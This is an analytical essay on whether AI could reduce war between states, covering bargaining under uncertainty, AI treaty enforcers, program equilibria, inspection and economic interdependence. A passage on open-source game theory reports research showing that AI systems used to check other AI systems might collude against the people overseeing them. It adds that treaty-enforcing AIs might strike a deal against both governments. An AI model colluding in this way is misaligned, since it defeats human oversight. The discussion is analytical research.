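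Some strengths also disappear when a state reveals them. If a state has found a flaw in its rival's air-defence software and mentions it in negotiations, the rival will fix it. The state could demonstrate the effect without explaining the method, but the rival would then start looking for the flaw. So the state has more reason to save the flaw for an attack than to bargain with it. As military power comes to depend more on software, more of that power may be lost if revealed.

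States may not even know their own strength. In his chapter of the 2025 collection, Fearon notes that a military whose systems may have been compromised cannot tell whether a failure is its own fault or an enemy's doing. He thinks this could make peace slightly more likely if it affected both sides about equally, because complicated operations would be riskier to start. Peace would then come from shared doubt, whereas optimists expect it to come from rivals seeing each other's strength more clearly.

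### Inspection and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models how the danger of revealing too much can prevent agreements to limit arms. Giving inspectors more access deters cheating by making violations easier to detect, but it may also teach the inspecting state how to win a war. A deal is possible only if the least access that deters cheating is no more than the most that the inspected state can safely allow. A state that wants to prove its strength faces the same problem.

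In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed nothing except violations, however tempting it was to cheat. They found the trade-off between transparency and security in three settings whose arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

After the Gulf War of 1991, for example, Iraq kept obstructing weapons inspectors even though it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors therefore had to examine both, and would learn how to overthrow him in the process. Saddam's fear of this was reasonable, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting his opponents. American officials wrongly took his resistance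 as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, Britain had military weaknesses it wanted to hide. Its Admiralty warned that inspections might reveal dangerously low stocks of war material, which were acceptable only while other countries did not know about them. Ministers also feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could count without permission, but they reached no agreement on armies and air forces.

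The Soviet Union and the United States worked around the problem in 1987, when they agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept these themselves. They later proposed to monitor a single Soviet factory with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

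Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that sees everything but reports only whether a state is complying with a treaty. An AI system could in principle do that job and then delete what it had seen. It could also report just a single estimate of an army's strength. Both governments would have to trust the system's hardware and software completely, since a hidden channel could leak one side's secrets to the other. Using AI to check treaty compliance also raises enforcement problems. War on the Rocks has applied the trade-off between verification and secrecy to AI development itself, where the evidence inspectors need may come from the same sites as the secrets.

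### When information hurts the party it describes

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* that even a competent and well-meaning AI adviser can harm the side it is trying to help. They mainly study advice that both defenders and attackers can read, but one of their examples closely resembles a military standoff.

In a model by Mattsson and colleagues, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table lists each side's payoffs.

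| Attacker's choice | Payoffs if the defender is strong | Payoffs if the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | defender 0, attacker −2 | defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | defender 2, attacker 1 | defender 2, attacker 2 |
| No attack | defender 3, attacker 2 | defender 3, attacker 0 |

Without the AI system, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking. So it chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

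Suppose there is now an AI system that knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly and acts in the defender's interest. If the defender is strong, the system reveals this, and the attacker does not attack. The attacker therefore knows that silence means the defender is weak, and responds to it with a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −3.5. The defender would do better if the system could commit in advance to reveal nothing, but the attacker would not believe this promise because breaking it would help a strong defender.

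Private advice can also hurt the side that receives it. In another example from Mattsson and colleagues, an AI system tells only the defender which of two possible situations is the real one. The attacker knows the defender will act on this advice, so it changes its own move, which lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2.

Unravelling can remove secrecy, but the standoff shows that it can also expose the weak to attack. The two sides in this game, however, cannot make a deal. A major attack leaves a weak defender with −10 and the attacker with 3. If the defender could pay the attacker 4 to stay at home, the defender would get −1 and the attacker 4. Both would be better off, although the defender would still be worse off than when nobody knew its strength. Transparency is therefore most dangerous between rivals that can't bargain or don't trust each other to keep a bargain.

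### What no forecaster could know

Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could predict wars well. An AI system could not predict a route of attack that a general chose by tossing a coin in private, because it would lack the physical information needed to predict the toss. Wars also depend on countless interactions that no one can observe, and small differences among them may decide the result. He therefore does not expect AI to reliably answer questions such as whether the United States and China will go to war in a given year.

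These limits weaken the optimists' case less than it might seem. Neither side knows the route before the coin lands, so A and B can both allow for this shared uncertainty when they estimate *p* and still agree.

Fearon's objection about testing is more serious. Forecasters can check a probability only against many similar events, and there have been no wars between great powers with today's weapons. Simulations of such a war depend on many assumptions. Fearon accepts that AI might improve them, but he thinks it would be very hard to tell whether the forecasts had become better or were badly misleading. If A's system gives A a 70 percent chance of winning and B's system gives A a 40 percent chance, neither government can show the other which system is wrong, so each will be inclined to believe its own.

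Kreps hopes that a common simulator could settle by convention which side is stronger. Even an inaccurate simulator would work if both sides accepted it. But the side it rated as weaker would have a reason to dispute it. Either side could also secretly run a better model and again know something the other did not.

### Spying from space

Reconnaissance satellites are the closest historical parallel, because they suddenly let some states watch others' forces from above. In an article for the Lowy Institute, the political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke describe their statistical study of satellites and militarised disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. States that could spy from space were less likely to be attacked in a major dispute. The result held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

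Early and Gartzke argue that spy satellites discourage attacks by making surprise harder. A large invasion force is hard to hide from a satellite, and the attacker knows that its target is watching. Unlike most spying, satellites keep working when everyone knows about them. States can therefore see who has the advantage, and Early and Gartzke expect an obvious advantage to lead to concessions more often than war.

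The finding is encouraging, but states did not acquire satellites at random. Most early owners also had nuclear weapons, which deter attacks on their own, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically. The study's proposed mechanism also differs from the one in the opening case. If satellites work by making surprise attacks harder, they lower the value of striking first, which would make war less likely even between states that already agreed about each other's strength.

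There is less evidence on commercial imagery, because it became widely available only around 2000. Early and Gartzke report in Good Authority that a limited test suggests such imagery also reduces aggression.

Historians disagree about the effect of satellites on the Cold War. Muszyński-Sulima's *Cold War in Space* (2023) argues that they ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence. *Hunting the Red Bear* (Elliott School of International Affairs, 2024) reports that Aaron Bateman has used newly declassified documents to show that the United States also wanted satellites for a military edge over the Soviet Union. Both can be right, since a government can use the same images to reassure itself about a rival's missiles and to aim at them. AI that analysed the images would serve both purposes.

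### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

Early and Gartzke applied their finding in early 2022 to the Russian forces massing around Ukraine. They wrote in Good Authority that without surprise Russia would need a massive and costly invasion, which could make President Putin hesitate. They added that satellites could show what Russia was doing but not why.

The United States and Britain knew a good deal about Russia's intentions before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. According to the BBC's *Ukraine*, CIA director William Burns went to Moscow in early November 2021 to warn that Washington knew what Russia was planning. The US and British governments then publicised their intelligence. A 2023 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, concludes that the disclosures did not change Putin's plans, though they may have stopped Russia from staging provocations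 as a pretext.

The Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), based on more than 100 interviews, reports that European intelligence services refused to believe warnings that a full invasion was coming. It also reports that the CIA and Britain's MI6 were right about the invasion but wrongly expected Russia to take over quickly.

That error matters most for the argument about AI. The warnings showed Putin that others knew his plan but did not correct his estimate of how the war would go. If Russia's overconfidence left no deal that both sides would accept, an accurate and believable forecast of Ukrainian resistance might have made one possible. But if the CIA had shared its actual forecast with Moscow, it would have confirmed Putin's optimism. To prevent such a war, an AI system would have to predict better than the best intelligence services did, and a leader who had ignored other bad news would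 have to believe its forecast.

Even a perfect forecast might not have prevented the war. A person directly involved told the BBC that Putin "felt like he had a closing window of opportunity". If so, he feared his position would get worse, and a leader with that fear may fight even when he knows the odds.

Early and Gartzke replied after the invasion, in 360info, that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. They also argued that visibility helped Ukraine once the war began, because its troops could find and destroy Russian armoured columns. The invasion shows that a state can attack even when it knows it has lost the element of surprise. But one failure does not refute a statistical pattern, especially since wars that transparency prevented leave no record.

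### A test for AI

The simplest test would be to have AI systems forecast current wars. Before each campaign, the systems and a panel of human analysts would record sealed probabilities for specific results, such as whether a city will fall within three months, and researchers would score them afterwards. Each system would make two forecasts, one from each side's information. If the two were accurate and close together, AI could help rivals agree. Good results in small wars would not settle Fearon's doubt about a war between great powers.

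Bargaining experiments could test whether better information prevents fights. Pairs of people would play the opening case for money, and some of those in A's position would get a report that was right 80 percent of the time. Fights should fall from 40 to 8 percent of games when B is weak with probability 0.6, and rise from zero to 14 percent when the probability is 0.3. Real players won't calculate so exactly, so the direction of the change matters more than the figures. In a further version, B could pay to corrupt the report. If fights then became common again, the experiment would suggest that hiding can keep pace with seeing. (How language models play such games is a separate question.)

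As states adopt AI surveillance at different times, researchers could also repeat the satellite study. If the technology reduces war only by preventing surprise, states that have it should be attacked less often, but they may not attack others less often. If it reduces war by showing states how strong their rivals are, those that have it should also start fewer wars, because they would less often demand more than a rival was prepared to give.

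## The view that AI would make agreements enforceable

Better information would not prevent war in the earlier example of shifting power, where A attacks today because its chance of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Both states would prefer a split of 160 for A and 40 for B, but B would have to promise to hand over 60 tomorrow. By then A could expect only 20 from a war, so B could break its promise, offer A 20 and keep 80 instead of 40.

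If something made B lose more than 40 whenever it broke the promise, B would keep it. A would know this in advance and would have no reason to attack. Some researchers think advanced AI could impose that loss. This may be the strongest of the optimistic arguments, because it addresses a cause of war that wealth and information do not.

### An enforcer for rival states

The essay *Freeing Thucydides* (2026) makes the argument most directly. Its title refers to the Thucydides trap, the idea that a rising power and a declining one tend to go to war with each other. The essay credits Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, with the idea that AI could end such traps. If rivals all disarmed, they could spend the money on other things. They stay armed because a country that disarms has only its neighbours' word that they will not attack, and they can break their word once it is weak.

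People inside a state can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them. States have sometimes created a similar authority over themselves. The American states gave control of military force to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty in return for rules that bind them all. But rival great powers have never trusted a world institution with enough force to hold them to a treaty.

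Rivals could find an AI system easier to trust than an institution run by people if they could give it control of weapons and be sure that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely. This would require AI systems that can construct the agreement and that people trust, though people need not understand every detail. The essay suggests that a billion "saintly" AI systems of only human ability might be enough to make this work.

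Even powers with incompatible aims could gain from such a deal. Suppose two powers each want the whole world to live under their own political system, and one has a 60% chance of winning a war over this. An enforcer that controlled the weapons could let them settle the dispute by a lottery with the same odds, because the loser could not reject the result and fight.

A deal is impossible only if the powers value each other's losses enough. If each state counts a loss of 10 to the other as a gain of 10, a war in which each loses 10 leaves neither worse off on balance, and the bargaining range disappears. *Freeing Thucydides* treats this case as contrived. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* also considers pure spite unlikely but notes that milder forms make every other obstacle to a deal worse. If each state counted only half of the other's loss as a gain, the range would shrink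 from 20 to 10.

According to *Freeing Thucydides*, small agreements would probably grow into a comprehensive one, perhaps very quickly. Once terms exist that everyone accepts, each party would rather give up its weapons for good than leave the balance of power open to challenge.

A rising state may have less reason to want an enforceable agreement. In the two-period example, B could expect at least 60 tomorrow if A left it alone, but the enforceable deal gives it only 40 in total. B signs because A would otherwise attack. A rising power that did not fear an attack would do better to wait and sign later on better terms, so the first small agreements might stay small for a long time.

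### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have worked out how a deal could be binding without any outside authority. Suppose two states face a prisoner's dilemma in which each chooses whether to arm or disarm. If both disarm, each gets 2, and if both arm, each gets 1. If only one arms, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Arming is better for each state whatever the other does, so both arm and each gets 1.

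Now suppose each state hands the decision to a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before acting. Both states submit this program:

1. If the other program is identical to this one, disarm.
2. Otherwise, arm.

Both programs disarm, and each state gets 2. A state that submits a program with different code faces an armed rival and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named such a pair a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the two-line program to a 1984 paper.

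The program is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that one irrelevant change to the code, such as an added comment, makes the programs treat each other as different and arm. Rival governments are unlikely to write identical code.

A sturdier program disarms only if it can prove that the other program will disarm. It arms whenever it finds no proof, so no rival can exploit it. Two such programs will both disarm, even though each is waiting for a proof about the other, provided they can search for long enough proofs. They are built so that a proof that both disarm would make both disarm, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that such a proof therefore exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts results of this kind into a form that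 a computer can check.

Alternatively, each program could disarm unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise simulate the other program and copy what it does, as in the disclosure programs of DiGiovanni and Clifton. Each simulated program may run a simulation in turn, but if that probability is 1 percent, the chain ends after about 100 simulations on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that the simple version does not work with three powers, because each simulation starts almost two new ones and their number keeps growing.

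Real inspectors would see only part of a rival's system, so Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments in which each program had partial information about its opponent. Greater transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs spread through a population. This suggests that imperfect inspection could still support some restraint, though the experiments used a simple game with a fixed set of programs.

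But Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a danger. They focus on people using AI systems to check on other AI systems, where cooperation between the systems is collusion against the people. A treaty would face the same risk. If the AI systems of two rival powers understood each other well enough to enforce a peace, they might also be able to make a deal against both governments.

The theory also assumes that the code a rival reads controls what the state does. A constitution that forbids aggressive war is a kind of program that anyone can read, but a government can ignore it. Handing weapons to an AI system would solve this problem only if the government kept no other weapons and could not replace the system.

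### Building and guarding the system together

Rivals might trust a system they built together more easily than one either had built alone. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which two AI systems create a successor whose goal is to act according to a treaty between them. The successor does not have to be loyal to either side. Each side can watch the selection of training data, the training and the tests, which reveals much more than inspecting the finished system.

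The two sides would then have to stop each other from altering the system. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests joint custody of the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. For example, each government could hold half of the key that unlocks the weights, so that neither could change them alone. But either government could also block a needed repair.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could keep an institution faithful to its original purpose for an extremely long time. Human institutions drift because their members die, forget or change their minds. An AI system can store its goals digitally, keep many copies and compare them to correct errors. If a new case raised doubts about what the founders meant, the institution could restart an early copy of the system and consult it. They think such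 an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

Even a few decades of reliability would be valuable in a treaty between great powers, as long as the guarantee outlasted the change in power.

### Whether rational agents would still fight

Some people discussing AI online have for years made a stronger claim, that sufficiently rational agents would never fight. On this view, two superintelligent systems would agree on the probable result of a war and divide the resources accordingly. If they could not agree, they could simulate the war and accept the result as binding. They might also merge into one system that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals.

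The claim depends on the assumption that rational agents can always bind themselves and prove what they know, but intelligence alone does not guarantee either ability. Clifton gives reasons why even very capable AI systems might fight. They may have no way to show how willing they are to fight, except through simulations that would take too many resources to run. A system that paused to redesign itself so that others could inspect it might also fall behind its rivals. And early systems could be able to start wars before they could make the necessary commitments, a problem that is part of the debate about the transition.

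Even with perfect honesty and perfect commitment, two states could still go to war if they committed to incompatible demands. Suppose A and B dispute a good worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war costs each of them 10, so each can expect 40 from fighting. If neither commits to anything, they split the good equally and get 50 each. But each can instruct an unalterable AI system to accept no less than 55 and otherwise go to war. If only A does this, B does better to accept 45 than to fight for 40. If both do it, they fight, because their demands add up to 110, which is more than the good is worth.

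Suppose both must decide at the same time. If A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B will bind itself, A can expect 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 40 = 49 from binding itself and 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 45 = 48 from staying flexible, so A binds itself. If B reasons the same way, they go to war, though both know the military odds and neither has broken a promise. In the equilibrium where each binds itself half the time, war breaks out in a quarter of cases, and each gets 47.5 on average, less than the 50 each would get if neither had the technology.

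Technology that makes promises believable can also make ultimatums believable. Clifton warns that a partial improvement in credibility could increase the losses from conflict by encouraging leaders to bind themselves to threats more often. *Freeing Thucydides* mentions the related danger that a country might already have locked itself into refusing all deals, but does not discuss two sides binding themselves to incompatible deals.

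One possible remedy is a commitment with a fallback. Each government could instruct its AI system to demand 55 but to switch to a second procedure, such as an equal split, if the two demands clash. Clifton describes a hierarchy of such procedures, each used when the one before it fails. This helps only if both sides include a fallback before making their demands, and a government may leave it out to look more frightening to its opponent. A treaty that banned binding ultimatums before anyone had the technology to make them would deal with the problem more directly.

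### What inspectors would have to find out

Verifying that a party is keeping an agreement is harder for AI than for missiles. Inspectors can read every number in a model's weights and still not know what the model would do in a new situation. A jointly trained system might contain sabotage that shows up only in a crisis. If the inspectors use another AI system to look for it, they need a reason to trust that system too.

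*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) distinguishes two facts that a rival would need to know. The first is that the AI systems it has been shown lack dangerous abilities or would refuse to use them. Even a system's own developers cannot yet guarantee such refusals, and anyone with access to the weights can often remove them cheaply. The second is that no powerful systems exist in secret. Establishing this could require tracking large amounts of computing hardware across a whole country.

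Sampling could help inspectors check the systems a state declares. If they choose 300 computing jobs at random and find no violations, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the jobs break the rules, however large the data centre is. But sampling cannot detect violations at a data centre the inspectors do not know about.

*Freeing Thucydides* replies that an agreement needs only enough verification to deter cheating, not perfect verification. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose B would gain 40 by secretly rearming and lose 100 if caught. A 50 percent chance of detection would deter B, because the expected penalty of 50 exceeds the gain of 40. If the penalty were 200, a 25 percent chance would be enough.

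But heavy automatic penalties make false alarms more dangerous, because a military penalty imposed by mistake could start a war. An enforcer with a 1 percent chance each year of wrongly finding a violation would have about an 18 percent chance of punishing an innocent state within 20 years.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think the inspection problem is nearly insoluble for AI in general. Their chapter in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. An AI system that manages supply chains can also coordinate drones, so it is hard to tell civilian from military use. AI is also used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that thorough inspections would expose secrets in both. States accepted inspections of nuclear plants because inspecting them reveals little about the rest of a country's military. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular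 idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

Their alternative is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would set standards to make military AI recognisable. Military systems might carry digital watermarks or run on distinct hardware. Companies could have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts and fear of exclusion from large markets. The cartel would make some later agreements easier to check, though it would not enforce peace.

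In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful about an agreement not to build superintelligence. They argue that inspectors could find a state project to build it without examining everything else, because the project would look different from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the wider economy. This is plausible for a huge secret government programme, but less convincing if private companies build superintelligence by improving the models they sell to the public.

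They also argue that states have less reason to cheat than a prisoner's dilemma implies, because even the winner of the race might face a war, lose control of its AI or see its own democracy collapse. Suppose a state gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. It then prefers to hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same, so inspectors would only need to show that compliance was more likely than not. A government that valued racing alone at 4 instead of 2 would race whatever its rival did, so the argument depends heavily on whether leaders believe that winning is dangerous.

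The United States and China have no AI arms control agreement so far, and in June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of one.

### What a leading state could do alone

Patell and Guest ask, more narrowly, whether the United States could reassure its rivals without a general treaty. They consider a case in which AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals. A rival that expected this might start a preventive war. To avoid that, the United States would have to convince the rival that it would not use its lead to threaten the rival's survival.

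In Patell and Guest's model, the United States must accept a penalty for breaking its word that is at least as large as its gain from domination. Gestures that burden it equally whatever it does later would not work, because a government that planned to dominate the world would gladly make them. Such a government has the most to gain from not being attacked first. Damage to the country's reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty, because a state that dominated the world would need little from other states. A promise might also fail because the next president had different aims.

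Patell and Guest propose modest measures the United States could start soon. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert action. Each is weak, but several together might reassure a rival somewhat.

Their more speculative mechanisms come closer to a real enforcer:

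- The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival.
- Its weapons could have built-in limits, so that they fired only in response to aggression or shut down inside a rival's territory. The territorial limit is easier to build, because a missile can determine where it is more easily than whether its country has been attacked.
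- An automatic switch could cut the power to important military data centres after a first strike.

These ideas have partial precedents. Nuclear weapons have locks that prevent unauthorised use, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed United Nations sanctions to return automatically unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But the locks don't constrain the state that owns the weapons, and the sanctions applied to a country much weaker than the powers that designed them.

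Economic growth could make any fixed deposit too small. Chips that are valuable today might be worth little to a country with superintelligence, so Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit over time or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The limits would also have to apply to every new generation of AI, or the United States could use a restricted system to design an unrestricted one.

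Patell and Guest conclude that reassuring a rival is very difficult, and would probably need technical breakthroughs, if the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Reassurance is much more feasible if the rival is unsure. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were dominated and 30 if it fought a preventive war, so that it attacks if it thinks domination is more than 30 percent likely. It sees a 50 percent chance that AI can confer a decisive advantage, an 80 percent chance that the United States would get that advantage if so, and a 90 percent chance that the United States would then use it to dominate. Multiplied together, these put the chance of domination at 36 percent, so the rival attacks. Measures that reduced the last figure to 70 percent would lower the chance of domination to 28 percent and prevent the war. If the rival were instead certain that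 the United States would gain a decisive advantage, the same measures would lower the chance of domination only to 70 percent, and it would still attack.

This is the most practical result in the debate because it does not require a perfect enforcer. It also means that as one side's advantage becomes more certain, reassuring its rival gets harder, even though the rival then has the most reason to want reassurance.

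### Whether leaders would hand over such power

*Freeing Thucydides* does not treat trust as a great obstacle. By the time such deals are possible, AI systems would already run much of the economy and the armed forces. Leaders would depend on these systems, which would also explain to them why a deal was better than the alternative. The deal would only have to look safer than going to war or falling hopelessly behind.

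But a leader can usually overrule or switch off an AI system that manages supplies, whereas an AI system that enforces a treaty is useful only if no single leader can do that. Experience with supply systems would therefore be weak evidence that a treaty enforcer was safe. A government would also be unwise to rely on one system to recommend, negotiate and enforce a deal, since a single hidden flaw could corrupt all three steps.

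A public dispute in November 2026 showed that the idea of handing over control to AI is unpopular even among people who build it. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. In *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), The Straits Times reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of "agency and control".

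Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Under an AI enforcer, states would give up some self-determination for security, so this principle counts against the most ambitious version of the proposal. Five days after Mills's report, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office.

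None of these people was discussing a peace treaty, and leaders who feared a nuclear war might accept what they reject in public today. An enforcer that all the parties could switch off together, but no government could switch off alone, might also satisfy them. People would keep control of the AI system, although each government would lose the freedom to leave the agreement whenever it liked.

### A peace that favours whoever signs it

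A binding peace would reflect the balance of power on the day it was signed. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that this could preserve the bad aims of whoever held power then. If AI systems were loyal to political leaders personally, the leaders of the great powers could divide the world among themselves, take everyone else's share and make the result permanent. Patell and Guest add that a technology that could make respect for sovereignty permanent could also make malicious principles permanent, and that it would make mistakes in an AI system's goals harder to correct.

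If the great powers had made such a peace in 1900, it might have prevented both world wars. It might also have preserved the European empires, because a colony that rebelled would have faced an enforcer that no one could defeat or persuade.

An expiry date would limit the damage but make peace less secure. In the two-period example, an enforcer that stopped working before B handed over its 60 would be useless to A, so A would attack today. The date would have to fall after the expected change in power, and if another change was coming by then, the states would face the same problem again.

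The parties could instead allow changes they all accepted. That would let them correct a mistake that hurt everyone, but any government that benefited from an unfair term could veto its removal. People without a government of their own, like those living in colonies in 1900, would have no vote.

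## The view that economies would be too closely tied to fight

An AI enforcer would punish a state that attacked. Trade may already impose some of that punishment without a treaty, because a state that goes to war loses its enemy's goods, customers and investment. Montesquieu argued in 1748 that trade makes nations depend on each other and so inclines them towards peace. Liberal thinkers have repeated the argument since, most famously Norman Angell just before the First World War.

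AI could strengthen this argument by giving rivals more to lose from cutting economic ties, but it could also weaken it by letting each make everything at home.

### How trade could prevent war

The simplest way trade could prevent war is by giving both sides more to lose, which widens the range of settlements they would both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a good worth 100 and each would lose 10 in the fighting. That range is then 20 wide. If each would also lose 15 in trade, it is 50 wide. Lost trade counts only if a state cannot replace it elsewhere. A country can soon replace its rival's steel with someone else's, but it may have to close factories if it loses a part that only its rival makes.

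Trade also lets a government show resolve without moving troops. Suppose a concession is worth 40 to a government that would fight for it and 20 to one that is bluffing. If each would lose 30 by suspending trade, only the first would suspend it, so its rival can believe that it would fight. States that trade little lack this option and may have to mobilise their armies to be believed.

Trade also creates groups at home that want peace. Kant thought a "commercial spirit" would restrain governments. In *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, Russett, Oneal and Davis interpret this as ties across borders that encourage accommodation. An article on interest.co.nz gives the current examples of Tesla, which makes more than half of its global output in Shanghai, and American farmers, who want to sell soybeans and grain to China again. But companies that compete with imports lobby for trade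 barriers, and some industries profit from war.

### How AI could deepen the ties

The AI industry already depends on several countries. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. China dominates rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. *Chips & tokens at the fault lines* (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026) puts China's share at more than 60 percent of mining and 90 percent of processing.

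Companies also use AI models from rival countries. Many American firms run Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they are cheap and easy to adapt. A downloaded copy keeps working if the two countries stop trading, so it creates less dependence than it seems to. Paid access to a model in a foreign data centre is a stronger tie for preventing war, because a company can lose that access overnight.

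AI could also make trade more valuable. If one country's AI systems became the best at designing drugs and another's became the best at designing materials, each country would lose more if trade between them stopped. Economic growth alone would not have this effect. A country that would lose 1 percent of its consumption if trade with a rival stopped would still lose 1 percent if both economies became ten times larger. That loss would deter war more only if the gains from winning had not grown too, as the argument from abundance assumes.

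Lost trade would be a small part of the cost of a war between the United States and China today. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025) models a conventional war that reduces each country's output by 13 percent. The estimated cost to the United States peaked in 2014 at 14.4 percent of consumption, of which lost trade made up about 1.3 points. AI would have to increase the two countries' dependence on each other's trade many times over for trade to become the main deterrent, and in a nuclear war the lost trade would matter even less.

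Small changes in the cost of war can still matter in the model because leaders bluff. The leader who admits to the higher cost has to make a concession, so both tend to understate their costs, sometimes so much that talks fail. If *C* is the two countries' combined economic loss from war and η measures how much private information the leaders have, the chance of a peaceful settlement is (*C*/η)², up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, a 1 percent fall in *C* lowers the chance of peace by about 2 percent.

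### What studies of trade and conflict have found

Fewer than 100 wars between states since 1815 have killed at least 1,000 soldiers. Researchers therefore usually study militarised disputes, which also include border violations and threatening troop movements. Their findings may not apply to wars between great powers.

Bruce Russett and John Oneal, the best-known defenders of the liberal view, concluded that trade makes disputes less likely. Their early work with David Davis covered disputes from 1950 to 1985, and *Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett 2001) extended the period to 1885–1992. However, Katherine Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, studied the years from 1870 to 1938 and found that low to moderate trade made disputes less likely, while extensive trade made them more likely. Neither level of trade affected whether wars occurred.

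Part of the disagreement is about how to measure dependence. Barbieri used a partner's share of a country's total trade, while Russett and Oneal compared trade with the size of the economy. Suppose a country with an economy of 100 has trade worth 2, all of it with one neighbour. Its dependence on that neighbour is 100 percent by Barbieri's measure and 2 percent by Russett and Oneal's. The second figure is closer to what the country would lose in a war. In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (1999), Russett and Oneal replied to Barbieri with data for 1950–92 and again found that trade reduced conflict.

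*The Capitalist Peace* (Gartzke 2007) gives less weight to trade itself. Gartzke found that economic development, free markets and shared foreign-policy interests predict fewer disputes and explain the peace between democracies. If he is right, two powers could trade heavily and still lack much of what keeps capitalist countries from fighting.

Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else may have opposite effects on the risk of conflict. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, compared pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, using trade from four years earlier to predict military disputes and controlling for distance, alliances, democracy and past disputes. More trade between two countries made a dispute less likely, but more trade with the rest of the world made one more likely, because a country with many other partners loses less by fighting one of them.

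For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the model gave a 4.46 percent risk of a dispute in 2000. Martin and colleagues then calculated what the risk would have been with trade at its 1970 level:

| Trade returned to its 1970 level | Risk of a dispute in 2000 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.46% |
| Only trade between the two countries | 4.81% |
| Only trade with other countries | 3.41% |
| Both | 3.67% |

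On balance, thirty years of globalisation had raised the risk of conflict between close neighbours by about a fifth. The effect was extremely small for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, so it is weak evidence about the United States and China. The theory also predicts that if the world divides into two coalitions, as in the largest wars, freer trade between them makes war less likely, because neither has anyone else to trade with.

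The finding about global trade is disputed. The Cato Institute's *Does Trade Integration Contribute to Peace?* describes research in which openness to global trade reduced conflict, perhaps because other countries prefer to do business with a peaceful partner. Both results could hold in different cases. A state can fall back on its other trading partners during a war if it expects them to keep trading, but it has more to lose if they are likely to impose sanctions.

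### Why cause is hard to establish

Trade and peace go together partly because fighting destroys trade. Martin and colleagues estimated that trade between two countries falls by 22 to 38 percent in the year of a dispute, depending on the method, and takes more than a decade to recover. In some of their estimates, trade began to fall up to three years before the dispute, perhaps because businesses expected it. Friendly governments also tend both to trade more and to fight less, so friendship may explain some of the peace that people attribute to trade.

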